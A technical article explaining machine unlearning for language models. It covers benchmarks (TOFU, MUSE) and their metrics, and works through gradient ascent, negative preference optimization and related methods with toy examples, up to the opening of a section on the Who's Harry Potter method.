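# Conservative and aggressive unlearning in language models: alternative tokens, logit subtraction and gradient suppression

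## What unlearning must achieve and how it is measured

Machine unlearning is a set of techniques for making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Large language models, which write text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, are trained on huge collections of text, mostly from the web, and can later reproduce parts of it. The unwanted data may be a copyrighted novel, a private person's records or dangerous technical knowledge. Much of the demand for unlearning comes from the law. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, cite people's right to request deletion of their personal data under Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, and copyright disputes such as the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

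An unlearning request specifies a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed from the model. The retain set is in principle the rest of the training data, but that may be trillions of tokens, so researchers usually use a small sample to represent everything the model should keep. The original model is the one trained on both the forget set and the rest of the data.

The standard of success is the retrained model: a model trained in the same way from the start, with the forget set left out. It holds no trace of the unwanted data, and it has everything that the other data could teach. Ren and colleagues put the task formally. If $p^*$ is the output distribution of the retrained model, an unlearning method looks for the distribution $p_u$ that lies closest to it among the distributions $\mathcal{P}$ that the method can reach:

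$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

where $D$ is some measure of distance between distributions.

Actually retraining the model would meet this standard exactly, but training a large model costs millions of dollars, which is too expensive to repeat as deletion requests keep arriving. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one person who requests deletion and a second who does so 31 days later. The GDPR allows 30 days for each request, so the developer cannot wait and handle both with one retraining. Outside auditors cannot retrain the model at all because, as *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes, they have no access to proprietary training data.

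Researchers get around this with small artificial problems. They fine-tune a finished model (train it a little further) on a modest new data set, then try to remove part of that set. Retraining then requires only repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set, which takes little compute. Such tests cover only what a model learned in fine-tuning, not what it absorbed in its original training, and *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) accepts this as a limitation "by design".

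### Logits, probabilities and loss

Given the text so far, a language model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum. Take the prompt "Isaac Newton was a famous ___", an example from Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*. Suppose the vocabulary holds only three words, and the original model's logits are 5 for "physicist", 2 for "musician" and 1 for "chef". Then

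$$P(\text{physicist}) = \frac{e^5}{e^5 + e^2 + e^1} \approx 0.94$$

and the other two words get about 0.05 and 0.02. Only the gaps between logits matter. Adding the same constant to all three leaves every probability as it was, a fact that *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026) relies on when it treats several logit-based methods as one family.

Training uses the cross-entropy loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token. The loss is 0.07 if that token is "physicist" and would be 3.07 if it were "musician". Ordinary training changes the model's weights (its internal numbers) in small steps against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

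Now suppose the forget set is a biography of Newton. A model trained without it might still have learned something about the answer from other texts. If its logits are 2, 2 and 1, it gives "physicist" a probability of 0.42, which is the target for unlearning. An unlearned model that still gives "physicist" 0.94 has under-forgotten, while one that gives it 0.0007 has over-forgotten, because that is far below the target. Real models retrained without the forget set can also give its tokens substantial probability. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) measured the probability of the informative tokens in a forget set for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and found 0.985 for the original model and 0.422 for the retrained one.

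### Three families of methods

Gradient suppression uses gradient steps on the weights to lower the probability of the forget-set text, without specifying a replacement. The simplest version reverses training, raising the loss on "physicist". *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls gradient-based methods the most direct and widely used approach. In the toy case, lowering the logit from 5 to 2 reaches the target, with a loss of 0.86. But plain reversed training has no built-in stopping point. At a logit of −5 the probability is 0.0007 and the loss is 7.3, and the loss can rise without limit. The model also uses the same weights for every other prompt, so a step aimed at Newton can change what it writes about Aristotle.

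Alternative-token guidance trains the model to produce a substitute, which may be a single token ("musician"), a refusal such as "I don't know", or a whole probability distribution such as 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. Training can converge because it minimises a loss that is bounded below, instead of maximising one. The difficulty is in choosing the substitute. For example, a model that calls Newton a musician with full confidence has lost the fact, but it does not resemble a model that was never trained on his biography.

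Logit subtraction leaves the original model's weights alone. An assistant model, smaller or built from part of the original, learns the forget set, and its logits are subtracted from the original's at each step of writing:

$$l_{\text{unlearned}} = l_{\text{original}} - \alpha \, l_{\text{assistant}}$$

Here α is the strength setting. If the assistant's logits for the Newton prompt are 3, 0 and 0, then α = 1 gives 2, 2 and 1, which matches the target exactly. With α = 3 the result is −4, 2 and 1, and the probability of "physicist" drops to 0.002. For "Aristotle was a famous ___" an ideal assistant produces equal logits for all words, so subtracting them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Some versions instead subtract the difference between two assistants' logits.

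Besides these three families, Ren and colleagues list methods that edit weights directly, redirect a model's internal representations or add instructions to the prompt. They sort all of these methods by whether the aim is to remove knowledge or only to hide it.

### What "conservative" and "aggressive" mean

"Conservative" and "aggressive" have no technical definition. They are informal labels for how far a method moves the model away from the original and how much it puts at risk. People easily confuse two meanings of "conservative". It can mean that a method causes little collateral damage (the loss of knowledge or ability that the model was meant to keep), which is desirable, or that it causes little forgetting, which may mean the method has failed.

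*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) tested a gradient method that penalizes drift from the original model's predictions on retained data. On Llama-3.1-8B, this method did no measurable damage to the retain set, but it lowered the forget-set score by only 2.0%. It was conservative in both senses, which is hard to call a success. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a gradient method whose updates weaken as forgetting proceeds, lowered the forget-set score by 22.9% and the retain-set score by 15.8%. The contrast did not hold on Qwen3-8B, where all three methods tested cut the forget-set score by more than 21% and the retain-set score by more than 11%.

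The literature uses the labels "conservative" and "aggressive" loosely. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026), which tested models that handle both images and text, calls NPO "the most aggressive unlearner" of its group. Ren and colleagues credit NPO with a "strong ability to preserve model utility". Both descriptions can be right, because the 2026 paper compares NPO with a different set of methods on a different task, while Ren and colleagues have the cruder gradient ascent in mind.

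The same method can also be conservative or aggressive depending on its settings. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tested gradient difference, which combines reversed training on the forget set with normal training on the retain set, and varied the weight given to the retained data. At a weight of 1, the forget-set score fell from 100 to 0, and the score on related retained questions fell from 51.1 to 41.4. At a weight of 5, the two scores were 60 and 47.4. At a weight of 0.5, where one would expect the most forgetting, the forget-set score was 68, so forgetting did not decrease steadily as the weight rose.

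Other strength settings have more predictable effects. In *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026), raising one setting from 0.05 to 1 lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge from 40.68% to 25.92%, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, from 66.84% to 58.84%. According to *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a higher learning rate (the size of each training step) or a heavier weight on forgetting easily lowers forget-set accuracy but often "breaks" the model.

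### TOFU: forgetting invented authors

Comparing methods therefore takes at least two numbers, one for forgetting and one for damage. The TOFU benchmark (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) provides both. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, 4,000 pairs in all. They fixed details such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations in advance, because many book titles in their first attempts contained "echoes" or "shadows". Since the authors are fictitious, a model can know about them only from fine-tuning on these pairs. In the task's three versions, the model must forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (40, 200 or 400 questions).

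The forgetting score starts from the truth ratio, which compares how likely the model finds wrong answers with how likely it finds the right one. One question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and GPT-4 supplied a paraphrase of it along with five wrong answers in similar wording, such as romance. For each question *q*,

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average of } P(\hat{a} \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|} \text{ over the wrong answers } \hat{a}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

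where $\tilde{a}$ is the paraphrased right answer and the exponents correct for the number of tokens in an answer. The paraphrase matters because the model saw the original wording in training and may favour that wording alone. Carried over to the Newton example, the ratio is about 0.03 for the original model and 0.68 for the retrained one. For the over-forgetting model with a logit of −5 it is about 750.

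Forget quality then compares two models over the whole forget set. Each question gives one truth ratio for the unlearned model and one for the retrained model, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 1 means the test detects no difference between the models, while a tiny value means they clearly differ. Because a difference in either direction lowers the value, forget quality can fall when unlearning goes too far. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) observed it reaching its maximum and then falling in this way.

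*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) counts a forget quality above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, while *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) requires more than 0.1. Passing means only that the test found no clear difference, although people tend to read the score as a grade. Differences are also harder to detect with a small forget set. By the formula that Maini and colleagues give, a gap must exceed about 0.30 to be significant at the 0.05 level with 40 questions, but only about 0.10 with 400. Scores from different splits are therefore not comparable. In Ji and colleagues' results, the original model, before any unlearning, has a forget quality of 0.001 on the 1% task and 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% task.

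Forget quality also measures how closely a model resembles one particular reference model, which is a little different from measuring ignorance. When Maini and colleagues tested a plain Llama-2 that had not been trained on any of the invented authors, it scored 0.003 against the reference for the 10% task, presumably because it had also never learned the style of the other 180 authors' answers. They also warn of the opposite error, in which a model that writes gibberish may pass because it assigns equally low probability to right and wrong answers. This does not always happen, since a model with random weights failed their test badly, but it is reason enough not to rely on forget quality alone.

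Model utility is the second score. It draws on three sets of questions at growing distance from the forget set: the remaining fictitious authors, real authors, and facts about the world. On each set it takes three measures, all scaled from 0 to 1:

- the probability of the right answer, corrected for length on the fictitious authors and taken as a share among multiple choices on the other two sets;
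- ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order;
- one minus the truth ratio, with zero as the minimum.

Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so a single very low number reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. If eight of them are 0.9 and one is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.81 and the harmonic mean is 0.48.

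Researchers still regularly use both scores. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) chooses each method's settings by the harmonic mean of forget quality and model utility. A different rule could select a stronger or weaker version of the same method.

### MUSE: forgetting news and novels

MUSE, the benchmark of Lee and colleagues, uses a larger body of text, all of it real. The forget set in its News task is 0.8 million tokens of BBC articles from after August 2023, too recent for the base model to have seen, and the retain set is other BBC articles. The forget set in its Books task is the Harry Potter novels, and the retain set is a fan encyclopedia about them, so the model should forget the books but keep general knowledge of their world. The comparison relies mainly on verbatim memorization, knowledge memorization and utility, which run from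 0 to 100, and privacy leakage, which can also be negative.

Verbatim memorization measures how closely the model reproduces text from the forget set. The model gets the opening of a passage and continues it, and the score is the ROUGE-L overlap between its continuation and the real one. Knowledge memorization measures how well the model answers questions about the forget set, scored by average overlap with the correct answers. Utility is the same question-answering score on the retain set, where higher is better.

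Privacy leakage asks whether an outsider could tell that the forget set was ever in the training data. A membership inference attack tries to do this from the model's losses, because text that a model has trained on usually surprises it less. Lee and colleagues run such an attack on the forget set and on similar text that the model never saw. They record its AUC, a measure of how well it separates the two, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The leakage score is the relative difference from the retrained model:

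$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

If the retrained model's AUC is 0.5, an unlearned model at 0.25 scores −50%, and one at 0.75 scores +50%. A large negative score indicates under-forgetting, with losses on the forget set still too low, and a large positive score indicates over-forgetting, with losses abnormally high. Lee and colleagues accept scores between −5% and +5%. They also track how utility changes as the forget set grows and as unlearning requests arrive in sequence.

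In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested how far these measures can be trusted. They trained 30 models with the forget-set knowledge and 30 without, then checked how well each measure told the two groups apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A version of the truth ratio scored 0.95 and the membership attack that MUSE uses scored 0.93, but ROUGE scored only 0.79.

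### Why a score of zero can be a failure

Comparison with the retrained models shows that a forget-set score can be too low, although many results tables mark these scores with a downward arrow, meaning "lower is better".

| Measure on the forget set | Original model | Retrained model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memorization, News | 58.4 | 20.8 | Lee and colleagues |
| Knowledge memorization, News | 63.9 | 33.1 | Lee and colleagues |
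| Verbatim memorization, Books | 99.8 | 14.3 | Lee and colleagues |
| Knowledge memorization, Books | 59.4 | 28.9 | Lee and colleagues |
| ROUGE-L, TOFU 10% | 98.6 | 39.8 | Ji and colleagues |

A model that never saw the text still scores between 14 and 40, partly because it can guess from general knowledge and partly because ROUGE rewards shared wording. The wrong answer that Carmen Montenegro "predominantly writes in the genre of Romance" contains eight of the ten words in the correct sentence, counting her name. Llama-2 scored 36 on TOFU's questions before it was trained on any of the fictitious authors.

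A model that never saw the forget set would still have a ROUGE score above zero on it, because any fluent answer shares some common words with the right one. A model usually reaches zero by no longer writing sensible sentences. In Ji and colleagues' test on the 10% task, plain gradient ascent brought the ROUGE score on the forget set to 0, with a forget quality of 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ and a model utility of 0. Forgetting too aggressively can also harm privacy, because abnormal losses on one person's records reveal that those records were once in the training data.

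It is better to measure how far a model falls either above or below the retrained model, as *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* does with token probabilities. On multiple-choice tests with four options, the corresponding goal is 25%, the level of chance. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) applies this standard inconsistently. It presents a knowledge memorization score of 32.31 as a success because retraining gives 31.70, but for verbatim memorization it presents its method's score as a success because it is the lowest among models that had not collapsed. A copyright holder might accept a model that copies less than one never trained on the text, but someone who wants to hide that their records were ever in the training data has good reason to object.

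## Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization: pushing the unwanted text down

Reversed training on the forget set is usually called gradient ascent, and it has no built-in stopping point. The effect of a single step on the logits determines how fast it overshoots the retrained model and where the lost probability goes.

### One step on the logits

Write $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$ and $p_v$ for its probability, and let $y$ be the token that the forget set has at this point in the text. By the softmax function,

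$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

The slope of this quantity is $1-p_y$ with respect to $z_y$, and $-p_v$ with respect to any other logit. Gradient ascent on the loss moves the logits against those slopes. With a step of size $\eta$,

$$z_y \leftarrow z_y - \eta\,(1-p_y), \qquad z_v \leftarrow z_v + \eta\, p_v \quad (v \neq y)$$

*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* derives the same slopes. A real step changes the model's weights, and the logits follow from them, but the toy case is easier to read if the steps act on the logits directly. Start again from 5 for "physicist", 2 for "musician" and 1 for "chef", with $\eta = 1$:

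| Steps taken | P(physicist) | P(musician) | P(chef) | Fall in the "physicist" logit at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 11 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| 14 | 0.015 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 0.0003 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 1.00 |

The first step barely moves "physicist", because the model is confident and $1-p_y$ is small. After ten steps the word still has a probability of 0.63. Two more steps take it to 0.26, well below the retrained model's 0.42. The push reaches full strength only when the word's probability is close to zero. *CE-U* (2025) criticises gradient ascent for this and proposes a loss whose push is strong while the model is confident and weak afterwards.

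The freed probability goes almost entirely to "musician". Each alternative rises in proportion to its own probability, so the most likely one gains the most, which makes it even more likely at the next step. The probability of "chef" peaks at 0.06 and then falls. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* describes the problem of "gradient spread", in which gradient ascent raises every other token in a large vocabulary. The formula only partly supports this, because every token does rise, but one with a probability of a millionth gets a millionth of the step.

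Because the loss, $-\log p_y$, has no upper limit, the model can keep raising it. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points to two ways to do this, lowering the target's logit and raising the others. In the toy case, each step from the fourteenth on lowers the logit for "physicist" by about 1 and raises the logit for "musician" by about 1. This adds about 2 to the loss each time but doesn't help the model forget anything more.

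### Catastrophic collapse

In a real model these useless steps do harm, because they change weights that the model also uses for everything else. *Negative Preference Optimization* calls the result catastrophic collapse. The paper tested gradient ascent alone on Llama-2-7B-chat, training for ten epochs (passes through the forget set) to make it forget 5% of TOFU's authors. Model utility quickly fell to zero, forget quality rose briefly and then fell too, and the answers turned to gibberish. On the 1% task, where the experimenters measured after every gradient step, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then dropped sharply. On the larger tasks it never reached 0.05.

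Early stopping is the usual defence, but the right moment to stop varied from case to case with no discernible pattern. That moment can also pass quickly. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had already gone through another unlearning method, and the loss on retained data climbed into the hundreds within roughly ten steps.

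### What retain terms can and cannot repair

The common remedy is a second term for the retain set. In gradient difference, this is the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the text that follows it, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\lambda$ the weight on retention. Training minimises the sum. A second version replaces the last term with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the current and the original model's distributions on retain-set text. This compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, whereas gradient difference uses only the probability of the correct token. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that the KL term offset more of the damage.

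Both terms protect what the retain set covers, but only for a while. Ji and colleagues printed transcripts that show the limits of this protection. They trained a model to forget a document about Isaac Newton, using gradient ascent with a KL term, and asked it when and where three people were born. The retain set covered Aristotle but not the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. After one epoch, the model still answered all three questions correctly, including Newton's birth on Christmas Day 1642. After five, it answered the Newton question by disclaiming knowledge of historical figures' birth details, which looked like successful unlearning, and it still placed Aristotle's birth in Stagira in 384 BCE. However, it could no longer answer the question about Hinton. After ten epochs, it answered the Newton question with "Sorry" and then "Christmas" over and over. The Aristotle answer gave 384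 BCE before it also turned into "Christmas", and the Hinton answer was an apology followed by "Christmas".

Gradient ascent lowers the logit of "Christmas" only at the places where the word appears in the forget set. Everywhere else in the document, "Christmas" is one of the alternatives and its logit rises, which may be why the model got stuck on a word from the text it was unlearning.

Ji and colleagues blame the small retain set for the loss of Hinton, because a few documents cannot represent everything a language model knows. Enlarging the set would help, but it would not limit the forget term, which keeps pushing at full strength however unlikely the target has become. The balance therefore depends on the retain term pushing back harder. Yin and colleagues saw this balance fail with gradient difference on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The method pushed the forgotten answers below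 the retrained model's level, and the Llama model lost most of its ability to answer questions about real authors and world facts.

Gradient ascent also has a problem when the forget set and the retain set resemble each other. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, analysed this for logistic regression, a simple classifier, and their formulas can be applied to a small example. Of 1,000 training examples, 100 form the forget set. One feature appears in 180 of the 900 retained examples and 10 of the 100 forget examples, and it always points to the right label. With a penalty of 0.1 on large weights, the original classifier gives the feature a weight of 0.83. Retraining without the forget set raises the weight to 0.85, because the share of examples with the feature rises from 19% to 20%. Ascent on the forget set combined with descent on the retain set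 lowers it to 0.57, because the ten forget examples with the feature depended on that weight. This moves the classifier away from the retrained one from the first step, so no stopping rule can make the result better than leaving the original classifier unchanged.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also tested image classifiers, comparing 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones. Most runs either did almost nothing or broke the model. With ten random images to forget, some runs of plain gradient ascent appeared to succeed, but the experimenters could identify the right learning rate and stopping time only by comparing the results with the retrained models. For another forget set, adding descent on the retain set worked, but removing 0.2% of the data took about a quarter as much computation as retraining.

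None of this involved language models, where the forget set covers whole authors or books and the overlap is harder to define. Yin and colleagues still found overlap in TOFU, where about 44% of the pairs of adjacent words in the forget set also occur in the retain set.

### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) attacks the lack of a limit directly. It derives from direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected answer, which is the text to forget. Let

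$$r = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the whole answer $y$, the product of its token probabilities, and $\beta$ is a strength setting. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log(1 + r)\right]$$

It cannot fall below zero. Since the gradient of $r$ is $\beta r$ times the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$, the gradient of the loss is

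$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{2r}{1+r}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight, $2r/(1+r)$. At the start the two models are identical, $r$ is 1 and the weight is 1. As the answer becomes less likely, the weight shrinks, at a speed that depends heavily on $\beta$:

| Fall in the answer's probability | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 | Weight at β = 1 |
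|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10-fold | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 100,000-fold | 0.48 | 0.006 | 0.00002 |
| 10-billion-fold | 0.18 | 0.00002 | 0.0000000002 |

At $\beta$ = 0.1, NPO still pushes with 18% of the force of gradient ascent after the answer's probability has fallen by a factor of ten billion. For a 20-token answer, that fall corresponds to each token becoming about three times less likely, say from 0.95 to 0.30. At $\beta$ = 1, the push has practically stopped long before then. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes exactly gradient ascent. Depending on $\beta$, NPO can therefore be nearly as aggressive as gradient ascent or barely move the model.

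*Negative Preference Optimization* also proves how much slower the drift is under NPO, for a logistic classifier whose forget examples have little in common. The distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps $t$ under gradient ascent, but only like $\log(1 + ct)$ under NPO, for some constant $c$. Late in training, taking ten times as many steps multiplies gradient ascent's distance by ten but adds only a fixed amount to NPO's. NPO's distance still keeps growing, because its loss reaches zero only when the answer's probability does and doesn't depend on the retrained model's probability. In the toy case, treating "physicist" as the whole answer, NPO's gradient weight at the target probability of 0.42 is still 0.62 with $\beta$ = 1 and 0.96 with $\beta$ = 0.1.

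On TOFU, the slower drift under NPO let forget quality level off after several epochs, by which point gradient ascent had collapsed. Retained data still mattered. On the 10% task, raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved utility and, unexpectedly, forget quality as well. The paper's explanation is that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, and a retrained model also gives well-formed answers with wrong facts. Raising the weight to 5 made forget quality worse again.

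### Where NPO's brake goes wrong

The weight depends on how far an answer has moved from the original model. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, argue that this is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose two answers now each have probability 0.1, but the original model gave one 0.9 and the other 0.2. With $\beta$ = 1 their weights are 0.2 and 0.67, so the answer the model had memorized better is pushed down less. They also found that on the 5% task, forget quality after NPO was 0.58 on the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 on the longer half.

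Their other objection is that NPO behaves like gradient ascent for most of the first epoch, because every weight starts at 1. Much of the loss of utility occurs then, before the weights fall enough to slow the unlearning.

Their variant, SimNPO, drops the original model from the formula and divides by the answer's length $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

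where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $\gamma$ is a margin that they normally set to zero. If $g$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the new weight is $2g^\beta/(1+g^\beta)$ divided by $|y|$. Because the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ adds up contributions from every token, the division stops long answers from taking most of the push.

Fan and colleagues report that SimNPO forgets better than NPO on TOFU and keeps slightly more utility. Later tests gave conflicting results. *Unlearning That Lasts* found that models trained with SimNPO often drift away from the original model, because nothing in the loss keeps them close to it, and lose much of their utility even with a retain term. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, found that SimNPO kept nearly all the model's utility on TOFU but forgot less than NPO. Because the settings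 differed, it is hard to say whether SimNPO is more or less aggressive than NPO without specifying them.

Wang and colleagues measured the effects of individual unlearning steps rather than final scores. Their "G-effect" is the dot product of the gradients of the unlearning loss and the ordinary loss on some set of data. A negative value means that an unlearning step raises the ordinary loss on that data. A good method should have a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and a zero or positive one elsewhere. For gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, the value on the forget set fell to about −350,000, and the value on other data also fell on a similar scale. The worst damage occurred between steps 20 and 40 of about 60, mostly in the model's early layers. NPO's values were far smaller in magnitude on both sets.

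They trace gradient ascent's excess to a factor of $1/p$, which appears when one writes the gradient of $\log p$ as the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$. With respect to the target's logit, the slope of $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which fades as the token disappears. Dividing by $p$ cancels that fading and leaves the $1-p$ of the toy case, so the push does not explode. Their weighted gradient ascent restores the fading by multiplying each token's term by $p^\alpha$. Holding that weight constant within a step gives a push of $p^\alpha(1-p)$. With $\alpha = 5$, one of the values they used, the push peaks at a probability of 0.83 and has lost almost nine tenths of its strength by 0.42.

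Besides slowing unlearning, NPO's weighting helped by tending to give more weight to examples whose removal did little harm to other data. But those examples often contributed little to forgetting, and some whose removal did harm other data still received middling weights. Wang and colleagues got better results by computing the weight separately for each token.

According to Yin and colleagues, this matters because NPO has one weight for the whole answer, so once a single important token has become very unlikely, NPO pushes less on all the others too. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also works token by token, but its gradient on a token becomes exactly zero once the target's logit is a set margin below those of a few chosen competitors. Until then, the loss lowers the target's logit and raises the competitors' logits.

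### The squeezing effect

Slowing the reduction in the target text's probability does not control what replaces it. In the toy case, the next most likely word was "musician", which is a wrong answer. But in a real model that has memorized a fact, the next most likely answers are often the same fact in other words. Li, Wang and colleagues use the term "squeezing effect" for the way lowering one answer's probability shifts it to other answers the model already favours.

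One of their examples comes from TOFU. The original model answers that the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes in English "to reach a global audience". After NPO, the probability of that sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and the ROUGE-L score from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model still named the right language, answering, "She mainly writes in English." This may not show that the model remembered the fact, because a model that had never heard of her might well guess English too.

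The comparison with a retrained model is better evidence that the leftover knowledge was more than lucky guessing. Li and colleagues sampled many answers from the original model, sorted them by probability, and had another language model rate how close each was in meaning to the memorized answer. The most probable fifth were the closest. After NPO, the unlearned model's answers scored only slightly below that group and well above the retrained model's answers.

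They also tracked these probabilities during training. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the likely alternatives first became more probable as the target became less so. Gradient ascent later destroyed these alternatives along with everything else. In another TOFU example, the resulting model answered a question about an author's parents by repeating "always". NPO was gentler and kept the alternatives, which preserved both fluent answers and paraphrases of the target.

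Their remedy adds the model's own confident predictions to the material to be forgotten. The token version, BS-T, replaces the single target token with a mixture. The target keeps a weight of $1-\lambda$, and the model's $k$ most likely tokens at that point in training share the remaining $\lambda$ in proportion to their probabilities. The logit of a likely alternative $v$ then rises by $p_v - \lambda q_v$ instead of $p_v$, where $q_v$ is its share among those $k$ tokens. With $k$ = 2 and $\lambda$ = 0.5, the first step of the toy case raises "musician" by 0.023 instead of 0.047. It also lowers "physicist" by only 0.040 instead of 0.064, so much of the change in this example is equivalent to taking a smaller step.

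The sequence version, BS-S, targets paraphrases more directly. It samples whole answers from the model and adds the confident ones to the forget set, so it would also suppress "She mainly writes in English." In Li and colleagues' tests, both versions lowered the probability of the target and its likely alternatives together, and the judging model rated their answers as more natural and less revealing than those of earlier methods. BS-S usually scored higher than BS-T, but it can also suppress confident answers that are legitimate guesses a retrained model would make.

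### When pushing hard is reasonable

Gradient ascent needs only the forget set and a few training steps, with no substitute answers to write or assistant model to train. NPO also needs the original model's probability for each forgotten answer, which a developer can compute once in advance. Both methods produce one ordinary set of weights that a developer can publish alone, whereas logit subtraction would require shipping the original model too.

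Training can also take little compute. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model's weight matrices and trains small additional ones, which the developer then merges into the originals, so the finished model runs no slower. But the developer must still choose how strongly to train. When *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* combined LoRA with gradient difference on a small model, 20 epochs failed to remove the target text. More epochs or a higher learning rate removed it, but also removed much of the model's skill at reasoning and dialogue.

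Small unlearning requests are the easiest case for aggressive methods. According to *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025), gradient ascent often works on small forget sets if training stops after a few epochs. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B, trained with gradient ascent and a KL term, kept most of its model utility when it had to forget 1% of the fictitious authors in TOFU, but none when it had to forget 5%.

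How much a model should forget also depends on the purpose of the request. *Negative Preference Optimization* concedes that broken or evasive answers "may be tolerable" if the only aim is to stop a model from producing certain content. A developer removing instructions for making a weapon has little reason to care whether the model resembles a retrained one on that subject, and may prefer that it forget too much. That would be a poor choice for personal records, because over-forgetting can itself harm privacy.

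Wang and colleagues adopt the stronger goal of removing as much of the targeted knowledge as possible, and expect that achieving it will usually also make the model resemble the retrained one. The two goals did not agree on the 5% task with Llama-2-7B. After unlearning with their token-by-token version of NPO, a score for how much of the targeted text the model could still reproduce fell from 0.77 to 0.02, but forget quality did not change.

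## Who's Harry Potter: training on generic replacement tokens

Neither gradient ascent nor NPO specifies what a model should write in place of the forgotten text. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) supplied a replacement for every token. They wanted the chat version of Llama-2-7B to forget the Harry Potter novels, and they believed theirs was the first effective unlearning technique for generative language models.

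### Two objections to reversing the loss

Eldan and Russinovich first considered reversed training and explained why it fails on a novel. Suppose Harry introduces himself by saying "Hello. My name is Harry." Reversed training would lower the probability of the final "Harry", which would make the model unlearn what "my name is" means. Most tokens in a novel raise the same problem, because predicting them requires knowledge of English but not of the plot.

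The other objection concerns tokens that do depend on the plot. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the original model gives almost all its probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". As in the toy case of the physicist, it would take many steps before "Ron" was no longer the most likely token. "Hermione" would then replace it, without the model having forgotten anything. Li and colleagues later measured this as the squeezing effect.

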